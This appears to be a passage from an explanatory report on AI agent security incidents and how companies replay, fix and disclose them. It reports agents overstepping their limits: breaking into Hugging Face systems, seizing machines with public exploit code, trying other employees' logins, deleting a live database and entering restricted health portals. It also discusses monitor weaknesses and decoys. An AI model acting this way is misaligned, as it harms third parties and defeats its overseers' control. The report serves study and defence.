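A software fix can let many organizations benefit from what one has learned. OpenAI helped Artifactory's developer, JFrog, test fixes that could also protect other customers. However, fixing one flaw at a time is less effective against agents that keep finding new ones. OpenAI blocked one route to administrator access on July 5, but agents had found another by July 13.

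Companies can also share indicators, such as stolen passwords or the addresses of machines that agents have used. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations this way in July. These indicators go out of date quickly if an agent changes accounts, so companies have to share them within hours or days.

Replaying an incident tests whether a new defence would have stopped it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place.

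The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to log in to some that belonged to other employees. The login attempts failed, but the July break-ins make such behaviour harder to dismiss.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also tested how often models attacked its infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers use. That change is easy to make, but it wouldn't help with an escaped agent that could write its own instructions.

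Outsiders can replay incidents too. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a system called ROGUE-AI that turns public reports into tests. It works in five main steps:

1. AI agents search for reports and check each one against the most detailed source they can open.
2. An agent writes down the task, the harm and the hazard that the report blames.
3. Another agent builds an offline copy of the situation and a control copy without the hazard.
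4. A model from a different company reviews both copies.
5. Current models attempt the task repeatedly in each copy, and ordinary program code checks whether harm occurred.

For example, in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live website. In the test, models that shared the live database deleted live data in about half of the runs, while models with a separate temporary database never did. This is good evidence that the shared database was the cause, though the researchers couldn't check Replit's own logs.

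The researchers collected 253 reports and built 108 tests covering 96 incidents. The tests cost $3.28 each, or about $350 in total. The reported harm happened again in 89% of the tests. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18–33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. One test imitated an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. The models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs and in none of the 30 control runs.

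The tests can also help developers find a remedy. When the researchers followed each tool's output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, all five models did less harm. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell to 2%. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, most of the harm still occurred. But somebody has to know about the hazard before they can write the warning.

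Running all the tests on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so developers have little excuse for releasing one without checking it against known incidents. But in 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary danger while doing its task. The tests are therefore much better at preventing accidents than at catching an agent that hides. Wang and colleagues have also made the tests public, so future models may see them in training and pass without becoming more careful.

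### How much should companies publish about an incident?

Outsiders need details to learn from a failure, and the details in incident records can be wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 incident records after checking them against better sources, and two more contradicted their sources. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the July attack should make all companies rethink how they secure AI agents, which they can do only if they know what went wrong.

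Some critics think OpenAI published too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that its technical report contained almost none of the agents' own reasoning. OpenAI quoted some short excerpts in the accompanying post, and the outside investigators published more. But short excerpts chosen by a company can't show how common a thought was or what the agent was thinking just before it.

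There is also a good case for withholding some details. On July 19, some agents noticed a publicly known flaw in a machine's operating system. They downloaded existing attack code, adapted it and took control of the machine. Publishing the flaw had given OpenAI a chance to fix it, but the agents used the information first.

Published details can also mislead an agent. For example, the ExploitGym paper gave the agents that attacked Hugging Face the wrong idea of how OpenAI scored the test. Their mistake didn't help Hugging Face, but it shows that publishing a test's general design doesn't have to reveal exactly how a company runs it.

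The safest details to publish are probably an incident's cause and timeline, how people noticed it and how long they took to respond. These help other defenders a lot but would be of little practical use to a later agent. A company has more reason to withhold unfixed flaws, the exact weaknesses of a monitor it still uses and the locations of its decoys. For example, OpenAI has announced that it is adding decoys to its research systems. An agent could learn this from the web and still not know which files to avoid.

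The agents' reasoning is a harder case because it is some of the best evidence about their motives, but it could also show later models which thoughts a monitor detected. Companies could give outside investigators the full record and publish a large sample after removing descriptions of how the monitors work. They could also mark such material so that other developers can exclude it from training data, though this would depend on those developers' cooperation.

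Secrecy is most useful when temporary. A company can delay publishing a flaw until its users have had time to install a fix, as security researchers often do. If it keeps the whole incident secret, other companies may repeat the mistake. Its own next model could still learn from the files the last one left behind.
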